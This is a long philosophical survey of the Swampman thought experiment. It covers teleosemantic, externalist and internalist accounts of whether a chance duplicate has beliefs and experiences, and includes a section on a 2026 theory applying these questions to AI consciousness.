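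Papineau's considered reply compares belief with water. We pick out water by its everyday role as the clear, tasteless, drinkable liquid, and chemists discovered that H2O fills that role. If you were dying of thirst in an alien desert and found a pool of something clear, tasteless and drinkable that wasn't H2O, you would gladly drink it, but that wouldn't show that the chemists were wrong. Similarly, everyday psychology picks out beliefs by their role in perception and action, and teleosemantics claims that states with a certain history of selection fill that role in the actual world. In an imaginary world something else might fill it, and we would care about that instead. Papineau grants that a large population of *real* swamp people would refute him, but he thinks imaginary ones don't count against his view at all.

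On this view, whether Swampman has beliefs depends partly on how we use the word "belief". If it always refers to whatever plays the belief role in our world, as many philosophers think "water" always refers to H2O, then he has no beliefs, only something that would serve him equally well. If it refers to whatever plays that role in the situation we are discussing, he does have beliefs. Papineau thinks teleosemantics is compatible with either use.

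Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2002) called their answer *A Pyrrhic Victory for Teleonomy*, and the victory does seem to undermine the theory's purpose. Teleosemantics was meant to explain what makes a state about a house. If Swampman's states can do everything that matters in a belief without any selection, then selection seems to be merely how such states arise in our world. Beliefs would be produced by their past, like red and tender skin, and whether they were also constituted by it would depend on what we mean by "belief". A philosopher who thinks the present state is enough could accept all of that.

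The comparison with chemistry has a further weakness, which Papineau partly concedes. Being made of H2O explains why water behaves as it does, but having been favoured by selection doesn't give a brain state any causal powers. Papineau replies that history is still a useful guide to powers we don't fully understand, much as it helps to know that an odd-looking spinning wheel was originally a bicycle. But he also says that if we knew all the causal powers of a mental state, we might not need its history. That makes history very good evidence of what a state does, and evidence of something isn't usually part of what it is. Papineau returned to the issue in *Swampman, Teleosemantics and Kind Essences* (2022).

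### Swamp cows and real kinds

Millikan has a different reply, which doesn't depend on how the word "belief" works. She argues that scientific categories must support reliable predictions from one member to another, "not accidentally but for good reason", and she calls such categories *real kinds*. What a biologist learns about one cow tends to be true of the next because the two share ancestors. Neander's example is a swamp cow, a chance duplicate of a cow. It moos and gives milk, but it belongs to no lineage, so by the standards of evolutionary biology it isn't a cow, however strongly we feel that it is. Swampman likewise resembles human thinkers only by coincidence, so for Millikan and Neander our feeling that he thinks is little evidence of what thinking is.

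Daniel Dennett is more impatient. He asks what a biologist would say if a cow gave birth to something exactly like a shark, and whether it would be a shark. The biologist would probably assume the question was a joke. Dennett complains that our concepts work well enough in the world we have, and that it matters little what we would say after a miracle.

Richmond agrees that Swampman can't serve as a specimen of a thinker, but he thinks a ridiculous case can still be informative. He points out that scientists have learned a lot about how toads hunt by showing them cardboard worms. Nobody objects that cardboard worms don't belong to the kind *worm*, because their use is to let an experimenter remove one feature at a time and see whether the toad still responds. Similarly, Richmond uses Swampman to remove selection history and see whether explanations in cognitive science still work.

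Richmond imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, without telling the scientists which is which. Both teams run the same scans and tests, and build models that use representations in the brain to explain how their subject navigates, perceives and remembers. Richmond can't find any way in which the team with Swampman would do worse. Its models would predict his behaviour just as well and be just as useful to a surgeon. So explanations that appeal to representations don't rely on selection history, and if the definition of a scientific category should include only what its explanations need, history doesn't belong in the definition of representation.

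This is a better argument than the bare appeal to intuition, because it doesn't assume that Swampman has thoughts. It also answers Dennett, since whether a case is far-fetched matters less than whether its oddity spoils the particular inference. Defenders of history can reply that when the Swampman team writes that its subject misjudged a distance, it is borrowing a standard of correct judgement from ordinary people, who have evolved. But they would then have to show that the borrowed standard explains something that Swampman's own abilities and goals couldn't, and Richmond challenges them to say what that is. His conclusion is limited to representation as cognitive scientists use the notion. It doesn't settle what an ordinary person means by "belief", and he agrees that history is needed to explain how a brain *came* to be organized as it is.

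A teleosemanticist could also keep functions and drop the history. Richmond mentions Bence Nanay, who in 2014 defended a version of the theory based on forward-looking functions, which depend on what a trait would do for its owner and not on what earlier traits did. A Swampman with such functions could have contents from the start. So the claim that content depends on function rules out contents for him only if functions are also historical. The lions and the swamp heart make that look less certain than the example of the pineal gland did.

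### The copied hamster

Philosophers on both sides talk about "the" intuition that an exact duplicate would think, and psychologists have tested something close to it. Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, showed five- and six-year-olds a machine that seemed to copy things. An experimenter put a toy in one of its two boxes and started the machine, and a few seconds later an identical toy appeared in the other.

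The experimenter then introduced a live hamster and told each child that it had a marble in its stomach, a blue heart and a broken tooth. The child gave the hamster some experiences to remember by tickling it, showing it a drawing and having it hear the child's name. After the machine appeared to copy the hamster (the second was a lookalike from the same litter), the experimenter asked which of these things was true of each animal.

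According to Hood's account in HuffPost, about a third of the children across the five studies thought the machine had failed and the second hamster had none of the first one's properties. The rest thought it had copied some properties, and they were more likely to think this about physical properties than about memories. Scientific American's *Children's Intuitions on Mind-Body Dualism Emerge Early* reports that about half the children doubted that the memories had been copied, or about 70 percent when the hamster had a name, Dax. If a third of the children rejected the copy altogether, the group who thought the body had been copied but not the memories may have been fairly small, at least when the hamster had no name.

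A child who denied that the second hamster *remembered* the tickling might simply have been using the word correctly, because that hamster had never met the child. Hood replies that children were more willing to believe that the machine had copied the events recorded on a digital camera. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a copied camera can contain pictures of an event it wasn't present for, whereas most people think that remembering an event requires having been there.

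In an adult version, Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, asked 98 people to imagine a machine that perfectly copies a hamster, molecule for molecule. The participants rated, from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), whether six physical and six mental facts about the original were also true of the copy. The physical facts averaged 5.77 and the mental ones 3.91. Only some of the mental facts were memories. One of the mental facts was that the hamster reacts to its name, which an exact physical copy would also do. Since people tended to rate the six mental facts alike, their doubts probably weren't just about the word "remember". But 3.91 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the average participant was undecided rather than convinced that the copy lacked a mind like the original's.

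These results make it harder to say that a duplicate *plainly* has the original's beliefs. Many people don't find this obvious, even when a machine has made the copy from a scan, so that the copy's states are causally linked to the original's life. Papineau allows that imaginary cases can show which roles we associate with words like "belief", and experiments are a better way to find that out than asking a few philosophers. But experiments can't show what actually fills those roles, or whether filling them requires a past.

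The doubts also lend little support to Millikan. In two further studies, Forstmann and Burgmer had participants imagine that the machine rebuilt the animal from its original molecules instead of new ones, and the gap between body and mind shrank. Using the same molecules gives the animal no extra evolution or learning, and neither Millikan nor her critics think it affects what a creature believes. People seem to be responding to something like an essence carried by the matter, and that response is a poor guide to whether Swampman is thinking about a house.

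## Dretske: experience itself needs a history

Millikan allowed that an accidental double might be conscious even though it had no beliefs. The American philosopher Fred Dretske argued in *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) that feelings need a history too, because what it is like to see red or feel pain depends on a creature's evolutionary past. If he is right, a new Swampman who stubs his toe will act as if he is in pain but feel none. Papineau's first reason for not eating swamp people, that they might be conscious, would no longer apply.

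This is a form of *phenomenal externalism*, the view that internal physical duplicates can differ in phenomenal character. The opposite view, *phenomenal internalism*, holds that, given the laws of nature, a subject's internal physical state determines what its experience is like. Pautz notes in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism* that Dretske admitted internalism seems "obvious" and "powerful".

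### Pumpkins, thermometers and parasites

Dretske's argument starts from the claim that experiences represent things. A woman who hallucinates an orange pumpkin has an experience of something orange and pumpkin-shaped, but nothing in front of her or in her brain has that colour and shape. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske compares her experience to a storybook. A copy of *Cinderella* contains only paper and ink, though there is a pumpkin in the story. Similarly, her experience is in her head, but the pumpkin is part of what it represents. This would also explain why a surgeon can't discover what her experience is like by looking at her brain, just as someone who can't read Chinese could study every mark in a Chinese book without learning the story.

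Dretske holds that a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property, which means carrying information about it. A thermometer carries information about the temperature, but McIntyre (1999), in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, points out that a long run of readings below freezing may also carry information about sweater sales. The thermometer represents temperature and not sales because its function is to indicate temperature. A faulty thermometer still has that function, so it can misrepresent the temperature.

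People give thermometers their function, but nobody designed our eyes. Dretske's answer is that eyes, like hearts, have a selected function, which in their case is to supply information. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, explains that Dretske uses inherited functions to account for experience and learned ones to account for thought. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same visual experience as an adult standing in the same spot, but only the adult has learned to believe that it is a tree. Learning is like painting numbers on a speedometer whose needle already moves with the car's speed. (Not every inherited representation is an experience. The visual system registers sharp changes in brightness at a very early stage, and we don't experience that processing, because learning can't make it available to thought.)

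Dretske's last and boldest step is to say that an experience's phenomenal character is what the experience represents. He imagines a parasite that attaches to a host only if the host's surface is at 18°C. To know what the parasite's experience is like, he says, we should look at the host, because the quality of the experience is the property of being at 18°C. McIntyre objects that a physicist could know all about temperature without knowing how warmth feels. He also borrows Berkeley's example of water that feels cool to one hand and warm to the other. Dretske could reply that one hand misrepresents the water, or that each hand represents how the water compares with the skin. Either reply would answer Berkeley's example, but not the objection about the physicist.

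Together, these steps imply that a creature without an evolutionary history has no experiences, because its eyes and nerves have no functions and so represent nothing. Dretske accepts this conclusion. McIntyre quotes him as saying of two physically indistinguishable brains with different histories that "one is the seat of thought and experience, the other is not".

Pautz is an internalist, but he has set out what he considers the best argument for views like Dretske's. A tomato looks round, and nobody could have exactly that experience without seeming to see something round. Yet the brain activity behind the experience isn't round. On Dretske's view, it is an experience of roundness rather than squareness because its function is to register round things. Internalists have more trouble explaining this. In *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?*, Pautz imagines part of your brain,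 in exactly its present state, coming together by chance in an otherwise empty universe. Round things would cause that state if the brain were connected to the outside in one way, and square things would if it were connected in another. So no physical relation seems to link this brain to roundness in particular. Pautz concludes that if it nevertheless has an experience of something round, the relation between experience and shape can't be reduced to any physical one. He is willing to accept this consequence, which Dretske's view avoids.

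### The car in the junkyard

Dretske's best-known defence of his conclusion uses his own car, a Toyota Tercel. Lightning strikes a junkyard, and the scrap happens to form an exact physical duplicate of the car, which he calls Twin-Tercel. (*Teleosemantics and Swampman* has a whirlwind instead of lightning.) A needle on the duplicate's dashboard moves as the tank fills and empties. The needle therefore carries information about the fuel, but nobody put it there for that purpose.

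If the fuel gauge needle sticks at "full" while the tank is empty, it misrepresents the fuel level in Dretske's car but misrepresents nothing in Twin-Tercel, just as nothing was wrong with the accidental duplicate that clutched its chest. Dretske thinks Swampman's senses are like Twin-Tercel's needle, in that they respond to tomatoes and stubbed toes just as Davidson's did but don't represent them.

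Dretske also uses the car to weaken our trust in the intuition that Swampman feels things. Most people would say offhand that a perfect copy of a fuel gauge is a fuel gauge. If they were wrong about that, they might also be wrong that a perfect copy of a conscious person is conscious. Pautz suggests that critics could reply that people give up their first opinion about the gauge after a moment's thought but keep their intuition about experience. The comparison also works only for someone who already accepts that experiences are like gauge readings. If a toothache is just a state of the nervous system, it doesn't need a function to hurt.

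Dretske's second reason for trusting the theory is how much it explains. It accounts for how a person can experience orange when nothing orange is there, and he knows of no other materialist theory that does this as well. If the best theory conflicts with an intuition, he thinks we should give up the intuition. Some philosophers have told him that the theory contradicts materialism because it allows physically identical brains to have different experiences. Dretske replies that two photographs can be physically indistinguishable even though one is of a man and the other is of his twin. Being a picture of a particular man is still a physical property, but it isn't a property of the paper alone.

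Dretske also has an argument about self-knowledge, which Skokowski sets out. A person needs the concept of red to be aware *that* something looks red to her. Thought experiments like Twin Earth suggest that having a concept depends on things outside the head, so Dretske concludes that awareness of one's own experiences depends on them too. But this argument shows at most that Swampman couldn't know he was in pain. Dretske himself insists that birds, bees and babies experience movement without having the concept of movement, so Swampman's lack of concepts wouldn't stop him from feeling a stubbed toe.

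### Does the toe hurt?

Ned Block thinks that what happens in the brain is enough to determine experience. In a remark that Pautz quotes, Block says that a "tricked" brain in a vat with his present brain activity would have his present experiences. If so, Swampman's toe hurts as much as Davidson's would have, and it is absurd to deny it. Pain is an especially awkward case for Dretske because it seems to be entirely a condition of the person who has it, whereas the colour of a tomato at least seems to be on the tomato.

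Pautz agrees with Block that internalism is true but denies that it is obvious. If it were obvious, we could immediately dismiss any theory on which experience depends partly on things outside us. Euclid held such a theory. He believed that we see by rays that leave the eye and land on things, so two people with identical heads could have different experiences if their rays landed on different shapes. Many philosophers still hold another, naive realism, on which seeing a tomato consists partly in standing in a direct relation to the tomato's own redness. Pautz admits that a headache does seem internal, so his reply works better for vision than for pain, and Swampman's toe remains a problem.

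Pautz thinks the critics should have objected instead to Dretske's appeal to the past. Suppose you look at a tomato for ten seconds. Now imagine a universe that is exactly like ours during those ten seconds but sprang into existence when they began. A naive realist can say that you would still see red there, because the tomato is in front of you. On Dretske's theory, you would experience nothing. His theory also implies that if evolution had given your present brain state the function of registering green, you would have a greenish experience, even if everything in the present were exactly the same.

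Pautz grants that this is counterintuitive. We expect a red light's meaning to depend on past conventions, but we don't expect that of its looking red to us. But he doesn't think the intuition is decisive. A person can tell that things look red to her without checking the past, and she may wrongly infer that the past doesn't matter. Pautz's three-year-old daughter could recognize a heart without knowing about evolution, yet on the historical view of function a heart must have an evolutionary past.

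Michael Tye tried to keep most of Dretske's theory and still allow Swampman to have experiences. Like Dretske, he held that an experience represents whatever would cause it under suitable conditions. But he suggested that, for a creature without ancestors, these could be the conditions in which its inner states fit its surroundings and help it to thrive. Tomatoes cause a state in Swampman that leads him to reach for them in the right way, so a tomato can look red and round to him from the start.

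This revision avoids the most embarrassing result, but without a history it is harder to say which surroundings count. In one version of the Inverted Earth thought experiment, an imaginary planet has a yellow sky, but peculiar light makes it affect people's eyes just as our blue sky affects ours. Swampman could function equally well on either planet. If his present surroundings determine what he sees, the sky looks blue to him here and would look yellow to him there, though his brain would be in the same state. A brain formed by chance with no surroundings would still have no experiences. According to Pautz, Tye had replaced the revision with a historical theory similar to Dretske's by 2012.

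### Blue, purple and green

Pautz's own case against Dretske relies on experiments rather than intuitions. Seeing something blue is more like seeing something purple than seeing something green. If what an experience is like consists entirely in the properties it represents, the properties that these experiences represent should resemble each other in the same way. On theories like Dretske's, these properties are types of *reflectance*, the proportion of light that a surface reflects at each wavelength. But Pautz points out that blue reflectances are, if anything, more like green ones than purple ones.

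The similarities we experience do appear in the brain. Pautz cites Brouwer and Heeger, who review studies of V4, a brain area that processes colour. Similar colours produce similar patterns of activity there. The pattern for blue, for instance, is closer to the pattern for purple than to the one for green. Arranged by similarity, the patterns form a circle much like a colour wheel. Pautz finds the same in other senses. For example, substances that smell alike may have little in common chemically, yet they produce similar patterns in the part of the brain that handles smell.

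The colour case goes beyond the familiar point that experiences change when the brain changes, because the brain patterns match the structure of experience and the external properties don't. Pautz says that the familiar point by itself favours neither side, because when you look from a yellow thing to a blue one, both your brain state and the external property it registers change.

A defender of Dretske could say that vision *misrepresents* blue and purple as more alike than they are. But on his theory a state represents only what it has the function of indicating, and it is hard to see how our ancestors' eyes could have acquired the function of indicating a similarity that wasn't there. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues that experiments threaten naive realism only if we add philosophical premises that naive realists reject. Dretske can't easily defend his theory the same way, because he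 accepts Pautz's main premise, that represented properties account for everything an experience is like.

The experiments don't show directly that Swampman feels anything, since all the subjects had ordinary histories. Dretske could concede that the brain determines how colours resemble one another but insist that only a brain with an evolutionary past has experiences at all. Pautz replies that if the brain determines what colours, smells and tastes are like, the simplest and most uniform theory is that it determines the rest of experience too. Dretske's position would also lose its original motivation. He required a history because he took phenomenal character to be what a state represents, and thought evolution explained how the state represents it. That reason no longer holds if the brain determines what blue is like.

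### When would the feeling start?

Davidson's Swampman needs only time to become a thinker, but on Dretske's view there can be no feeling until Swampman has descendants. Dretske holds that learning can provide thoughts, while experiences depend on inherited functions, so Swampman could drink coffee every morning until he was ninety and never taste it. It is unclear whether he could even think about coffee. McIntyre reads Dretske as allowing either selection or learning to give a system its function. In Skokowski's account, however, learning works by calibrating inherited senses, so Swampman, who inherited none, could only "replica-learn", as Millikan and Neander say.

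Suppose lightning also creates a swampwoman, and she and Swampman have children. Over many generations, the descendants who see well leave more offspring than those who see badly. Eventually the family's eyes have been useful for long enough to have a selected function, and on Dretske's view its members have experiences from then on. Yet a descendant's nervous system could work exactly as Swampman's did. She would feel pain when she burned her hand, although Swampman felt nothing when he was in the same internal state. Feeling could therefore begin in the family without any internal change, and nobody would notice, because every generation would complain about burns in the same way.

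The change would have no exact date, because selection works gradually. This matters little for hearts, where the only question is when a pump began to count as having a function. For pain, it means there may be no fact about whether a particular great-grandchild suffered. Dretske could reply that experience must also have emerged gradually in our own ancestors. But their nervous systems were changing at the time, whereas the swamp family could begin to have experiences without any change except a longer history.

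If learning could provide the functions that experience requires, the wait would be shorter, but the result would be even stranger. Swampman might stub his toe on Monday and feel nothing, then stub it on Tuesday and feel pain, even though the same signals travelled along the same nerves both times. He would say that both had hurt, and an internalist will see this as a good reason to think that they did.

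### Bearing the consequences

A proposal from September 2026 requires a much shorter history. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) presents causal liability theory, which holds that a first-person point of view arises only in a process that bears the consequences of what it did earlier. The process must meet four conditions. It must continue through an unbroken chain of physical causes. It must settle for itself between alternatives, as an animal does when it turns left rather than right. What it settles must affect the conditions under which it settles things later. Those effects must stay within the same causal history, so that no copy can take them over.

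Khadangi claims that these conditions pick out which physical process, if any, is a candidate for having experiences. Khadangi also conjectures, more strongly, that meeting them is necessary and sufficient for being a subject of experience in the most minimal sense. Neither claim explains why pain feels the way it does.

On this theory, as on Dretske's, an internal match isn't enough. Khadangi imagines two AI systems, Mirror and Heir, that start out identical. Other software repeatedly shuts Mirror down and loads its stored state into a new process. Heir keeps running as a single process, and its decisions permanently alter its own memory and resources. Both can produce the same sentence expressing worry that a decision will change them forever. According to the stronger claim, only Heir could be a subject with something at stake.

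Swampman has a much stronger case for being conscious on this theory than on Dretske's. He has no past when he first appears, but his first step changes what he sees and does next, and he ends up in the water if he chooses badly. He should therefore qualify almost at once. His feelings would also begin with some activity inside him, rather than with a change in how long his family had existed. Khadangi also accepts that if a bacterium meets the four conditions, the stronger claim makes it a subject of some very simple kind.

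Khadangi's conclusion about present AI is conditional. Many chatbots don't learn while they are running, keep their memories in databases that other people can edit, and run on processes that engineers can replace at any time. If such a system also has no lasting way for its decisions to reshape its later ones, it doesn't meet the conditions, and on the stronger claim it has no experiences. Its talk of fear or hope is weak evidence that it does, because it learned to talk from people who have feelings. But Khadangi doesn't rule out conscious machines, and thinks a future system could meet the conditions if engineers built and ran it differently.

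Khadangi also tested whether researchers can measure some of these distinctions in language models. In eight models, forcing a choice between two likely next words left measurable differences in the model's internal states eight steps later. In another experiment, Khadangi shut down the program running a model and had a new one continue from the saved state. The new program reproduced the original computation exactly in all 12 trials. Khadangi says these results concern only the weaker claim and are no evidence about consciousness.

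The first result makes the verdict on chatbots less secure. Khadangi says that a decision's effects needn't be permanent and that even a brief change in working memory can be enough. A model whose choice of one word alters how it processes later words within one uninterrupted run seems to come close to that. To exclude such a model, Khadangi has to explain why the effects must last beyond the run, when Swampman could qualify within seconds. Khadangi also raises the objection to the stronger claim that something might meet all four conditions and still feel nothing. Khadangi denies that this is possible but admits that the denial is part of the conjecture and doesn't follow from the formal theory.

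## The present state is enough

Phenomenal internalists think that Swampman feels pain the first time he stubs his toe. Some add that he can think about his toe, and much else, as soon as he appears. The second claim needs more argument than the first, because a thought, perhaps unlike a pain, has to be about something.

### Nothing left for the past to do

Once the present state of the brain is fixed, the distant past has no further causal effect. Suppose Davidson burned his hand on a stove when he was six. The burn can affect him as an adult only through the changes it left, mostly in his brain, and the lightning has given Swampman a brain with all the same changes. In Davidson's place, Swampman would flinch from a hot stove just as Davidson would, and he would give a doctor the same answers about where it hurts and how much. If chance plays a part in what brains do, he would give those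 answers with the same probability as Davidson.

Horgan and Tienson (2002) make the same kind of argument about things distant in space. A tomato affects what a woman sees only by stimulating her eyes, and her eyes affect what she sees only by sending impulses to her brain. They conclude that her experience would be exactly the same if something quite different supplied the same impulses, even if she were a brain in a vat. Past events also affect her experience only through a chain of causes leading to her brain, so the argument seems to cover them too.

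The argument is weakest where it moves from what *causes* an experience to what makes it the experience it is. Dretske, who thought that experience needs an evolutionary history, could accept every causal step. He thought that the past helps to make a nervous state a pain without acting on the nerves in some extra way, much as a photograph's past makes it a picture of one twin and not the other.

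Internalists can answer that the photograph is a poor analogy for pain. Which twin the photograph shows has no effect on how the print behaves, but pain seems to make people yell and say that it hurts. If pain depended on causal history, the same neural processes would make Swampman and Davidson yell, but Swampman would feel no pain. It would then be hard to see what pain contributed to the yelling even in Davidson.

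This is a good reason to prefer internalism, but it isn't a proof. Saad points out in *Lessons from the Void* that we can conceive of a world in which internal states fix experience and of one in which they don't, so we can't tell by reflection alone which we live in. That makes experimental evidence more important. Pautz notes that neuroscientists typically favour internalism, and the match he describes between colour experience and brain activity gives them some reason to.

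### Water in nearby worlds

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that Swampman's present state gives him thoughts as well. For Fodor, a thought's meaning depends on what *would* cause it, regardless of what has caused it so far. In a 1994 passage quoted in *Twins, Swampmen and Our Interpretive Practice*, he says that a thought means, roughly, whatever would cause it in "nearby possible worlds", meaning ways that things could easily have gone. Swampman has never come across water, but he would think "water" if someone handed him a glass of it. His "water" thoughts are therefore about water, because water causes them in those nearby worlds. Fodor also thinks that an unbiased person would credit Swampman with many of Davidson's thoughts, such as that it is Wednesday. Artiga (2012) likewise observes that although Swampman lacks our causal history, his brain states seem to support the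 same counterfactuals, or truths about what would happen if things were different.

The problem of the frog and the pellets arises again here, because a glass of gin would also make Swampman think "water". Fodor has to explain why that thought would be a mistake rather than a correct thought about water-or-gin. In earlier work he had proposed that one connection depends on the other. Gin causes "water" thoughts only because it looks like water, and water causes them. If water stopped causing them, gin would stop too. But if gin stopped, say because Swampman began to smell his drinks first, water would still cause them. On Fodor's account, this one-way dependence makes the thought about water. An ordinary speaker's thoughts clearly have this dependence because she learned the word from water. Fodor has to say that Swampman's brain has the dependence without that explanation, which seems reasonable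 for an exact duplicate.

Fodor's account seems to conflict with the usual judgment about Twin Earth. The Earth woman and her double are disposed to call the same things "water", so if they switched planets, the account seems to imply that each would at once mean what the other had meant, and that neither would be making the mistake Davidson attributed to them. Fodor knew that Swampman supports his account and Twin Earth counts against it, and he gave priority to Swampman: "Swampman eats Twins". He also came to hold that the laws of nature rule out Twin Earth, because nothing but H2O could behave just like water. This argument is less help with chicory and endive, since both exist.

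Fodor makes one exception, for *demonstrative* thoughts, which pick out a particular thing as "that one". If Swampman looks at a heron and thinks "that bird is tall", an identical heron in the same place would have caused the same thought, so which bird the thought is about must depend on which one actually caused it, not on what would cause it. The exception matters for memory because "that stove burned me" is also about one particular thing, and no stove helped cause Swampman's apparent memory. On Fodor's account, then, Swampman can think about stoves and burns in general, but presumably not about the stove in Davidson's childhood.

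### Imagining that you are the duplicate

Kirk Ludwig, one of the two critics who thought Davidson's theory of interpretation conflicted with Swampman, gives a more cautious defence of the view that the duplicate has thoughts. In *Duplicating Thoughts*, Ludwig (1996) supposes that a chance duplicate of himself, which he calls "Duped", comes into existence as he finishes the paper's first sentence. Duped might be sitting at its own computer and go on to write the rest of the paper.

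Duped can't have all of Ludwig's thoughts, whichever theory of content is true. Ludwig's thought "I am hungry" is about Ludwig, while Duped's is about Duped. Many names would also fail to refer when Duped uses them. Ludwig might pick someone out as "the man I met last Friday in my office", but Duped met nobody last Friday.

To find out whether Duped could have any thoughts, Ludwig imagines that he himself is Duped. He would then be wrong in thinking that someone had invited him to write his paper, and he would have no parents, no wife and no training in philosophy. He would find the suggestion that he is Duped incredible and could argue powerfully against it. Yet he can work out in some detail which of his thoughts would survive discovering that it was true, and the story seems to make sense. Someone might object that he is only imagining himself in Duped's place. Ludwig replies that he is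 keeping his thoughts as he is aware of them and changing the past behind them, and that we would notice if this involved an obvious contradiction.

Ludwig calls the surviving thoughts "Cartesian", after Descartes, who wondered how much he could still be sure of if a demon had deceived him about everything outside his mind. Ludwig thinks Twin Earth shows at most that *some* thoughts depend on a person's surroundings, and he finds no independent reason to suppose that all do. Davidson did offer a reason, arguing that words like "feet" and "quills" also get their meaning from past dealings with things.

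Ludwig separately answers Davidson's point about learning. If learning a word means consciously working out what it means, people have learned very few of the words they know. If it only means that something caused them to use the word as they do, Swampman has learned words too, since something caused him to use them as he does. Davidson could reply that learning requires the right kind of cause, but he would then have to explain why the kind matters when the resulting habits are the same.

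Ludwig leaves open whether Duped thinks. Unlike Davidson and Fodor, he finds our intuitions about Swampman "remarkably silent", and he says that whether a physical duplicate would think is an empirical question. Duped would behave the same way whatever the answer, so any evidence would have to come indirectly, from how thought and the brain are related in ordinary people. His exercise in imagination also has limits, since before anyone knew chemistry, people could imagine water without hydrogen and notice no contradiction either.

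### The mixed view

A philosopher can agree with the internalists about feeling and with Davidson or Millikan about content. Millikan suggested something similar when she remarked that an accidental double might be conscious without having beliefs. Papineau later set out the full view, covering feeling in his writing on consciousness and content in his writing on Swampman.

Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, argues that sensory experiences are intrinsic states, dependent only on how a person is in herself. Block had said that experiences contain some "mental paint", a quality that doesn't consist in representing anything, alongside features that do represent. Papineau thinks "it's all paint". He agrees that experiences represent things, but only as sentences do. "Elvis once visited Paris" is a row of marks that could have meant something else, or nothing.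 Similarly, the state someone is in when she sees a yellow ball could have represented something else if it had been connected to the world differently.

Papineau (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, defends this view with an argument about causes. An experience is a concrete event that has effects here and now. Representing a yellow ball means standing in a relation to an abstract condition, which may not hold anywhere, as when the ball is a hallucination. Papineau thinks such a relation can't cause anything, so an experience can't consist in it. Pautz objects that representing can have effects if it depends closely enough on brain states that have them. Papineau answers that science has never found a cause of this sort anywhere else. This is a fair challenge, though people often explain what someone did by saying how things looked to her.

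For content, Papineau still requires a history of selection. Peter Schulte objects that such a history, unlike the chemistry of water, doesn't explain what its bearer does now. Papineau replies in his 2022 paper that it instead explains why certain features keep occurring together. Animals that represent the world can usually recognize a thing from many angles, reach the result through intermediate steps and adjust their responses by learning. They didn't all inherit this combination from one ancestor, since sophisticated eyes alone have evolved dozens of times. Similar selection pressures produced it repeatedly, just as they gave swallows, bats and dragonflies the equipment for catching insects in the air. Papineau concludes that these pressures are the essence of representation, and that Swampman would be a "fake" representer.

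This explains why the features go together across species, but Swampman has all of them, and they work well in him. Papineau allows that it can be "perfectly productive" to study representation without considering history. So his verdict seems to exclude Swampman from a scientific category without denying him anything he could use. Together, the two halves of Papineau's view imply that Swampman feels whatever Davidson would have felt, but that these feelings don't represent anything.

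Horgan and Tienson would reject that combination, because they think feeling and content are inseparable. When two people listen to the same speech and only one knows the language, they hear the same sounds but have very different experiences. The experience also differs when a single listener hears "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a complaint about guests rather than about being a guest. If understanding is part of what an experience is like, then a duplicate whose experiences have the same phenomenal character as the original's must share some of his understanding, so Swampman would think as well as feel.

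A defender of the mixed view can reply that the difference between the two listeners accompanies understanding in ordinary people but isn't part of it, and that Swampman would have the experience without the understanding. This reply is consistent, but it is hard to believe when applied to a particular case. On this view, Swampman could hear a joke, have the whole experience of getting it, laugh, and explain it to the person next to him without understanding any of it.

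### What Swampman would seem to remember

All these internalists can agree that Swampman's apparent memory of the stove has the same sensory qualities as Davidson's memory would have had, including the red glow and the sting. They disagree about what else Swampman has.

Horgan and Tienson can attribute the most mental content to Swampman. They imagine a disembodied mind whose experiences exactly match yours. When you think about Bill Clinton, your thought refers to a particular man. The other mind's matching thought refers to nobody, because that mind has never stood in the right relation to any such man. Yet both thoughts presuppose that there is someone of a certain description. Swampman's apparent memory would likewise presuppose that there was a stove and that it once burned him, though no stove ever did. He would be like someone who sincerely believes in a brother he never had. His belief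 would refer to nothing, but it would still be a belief, and a mistaken one. Ludwig and Fodor should say something similar, since both allow Swampman general thoughts.

On the mixed view, Swampman has the picture without the belief, and it is less clear that the picture could *seem* to him to be a memory. Papineau says that people usually identify their own sensory experiences by noticing which beliefs those experiences incline them to form. Swampman has no beliefs yet, so he couldn't do that. He may not need to if the sense of having been here before is itself a feeling. Déjà vu suggests that it may be, because people can feel strongly that they have been somewhere while knowing that they haven't. But the thought that something happened "when I was six, in the kitchen" doesn't look like a feeling. On the mixed view, then, Swampman has all of Davidson's phenomenal character, but he is in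 the same conscious state only if seeming to remember requires nothing more.

### The blue triangle

Saad raises a puzzle for internalists with a case like Pautz's, in which a brain forms by chance in empty space (physicists call this a Boltzmann brain). The brain is in the same internal state as yours when you look at a blue triangle, so according to phenomenal internalism it also has an experience as of a blue triangle. Saad asks what general principle could explain why. We would expect the principle to rely on some physical connection that the brain has to blue triangles but not to, say, green squares.

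It is hard to find one. The brain has no triangle to see and no body to move, and how it would behave with a body depends on how we connected it, as in Pautz's case. It also doesn't belong to a population in which triangles normally produce this state. A theory like Dretske's avoids the puzzle by denying that the brain has any experience. In Saad's general version, a person experiences a property only if she is in an internal state that plays a suitable role and would vary with that property under the best conditions. Your state meets this test for blue triangles, but the lone brain's state doesn't vary with anything.

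The puzzle is less of a threat to Swampman, who has eyes, hands and surroundings to perceive. Saad leaves open how to define the best conditions. They might be those in which the state evolved, or those in which nothing interferes with it. Swampman could meet the second requirement immediately. Someone could therefore give up internalism because of the brain in space and still believe that Swampman feels pain in his toe.

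Internalists who still want to say that the brain has the experience have several replies. Pautz takes the relation between an experience and a shape to be basic, and he describes two ways of connecting it to the brain. Laws of nature beyond those of physics could link each type of brain state with a shape. Or brain states could give rise to the relation with a necessity stronger than that of natural laws, as some philosophers think natural facts give rise to moral ones. Both proposals need a huge number of connections that nothing explains. Pautz admits that it looks arbitrary for a pattern of firing nerve cells to yield an experience of roundness rather than some other shape.

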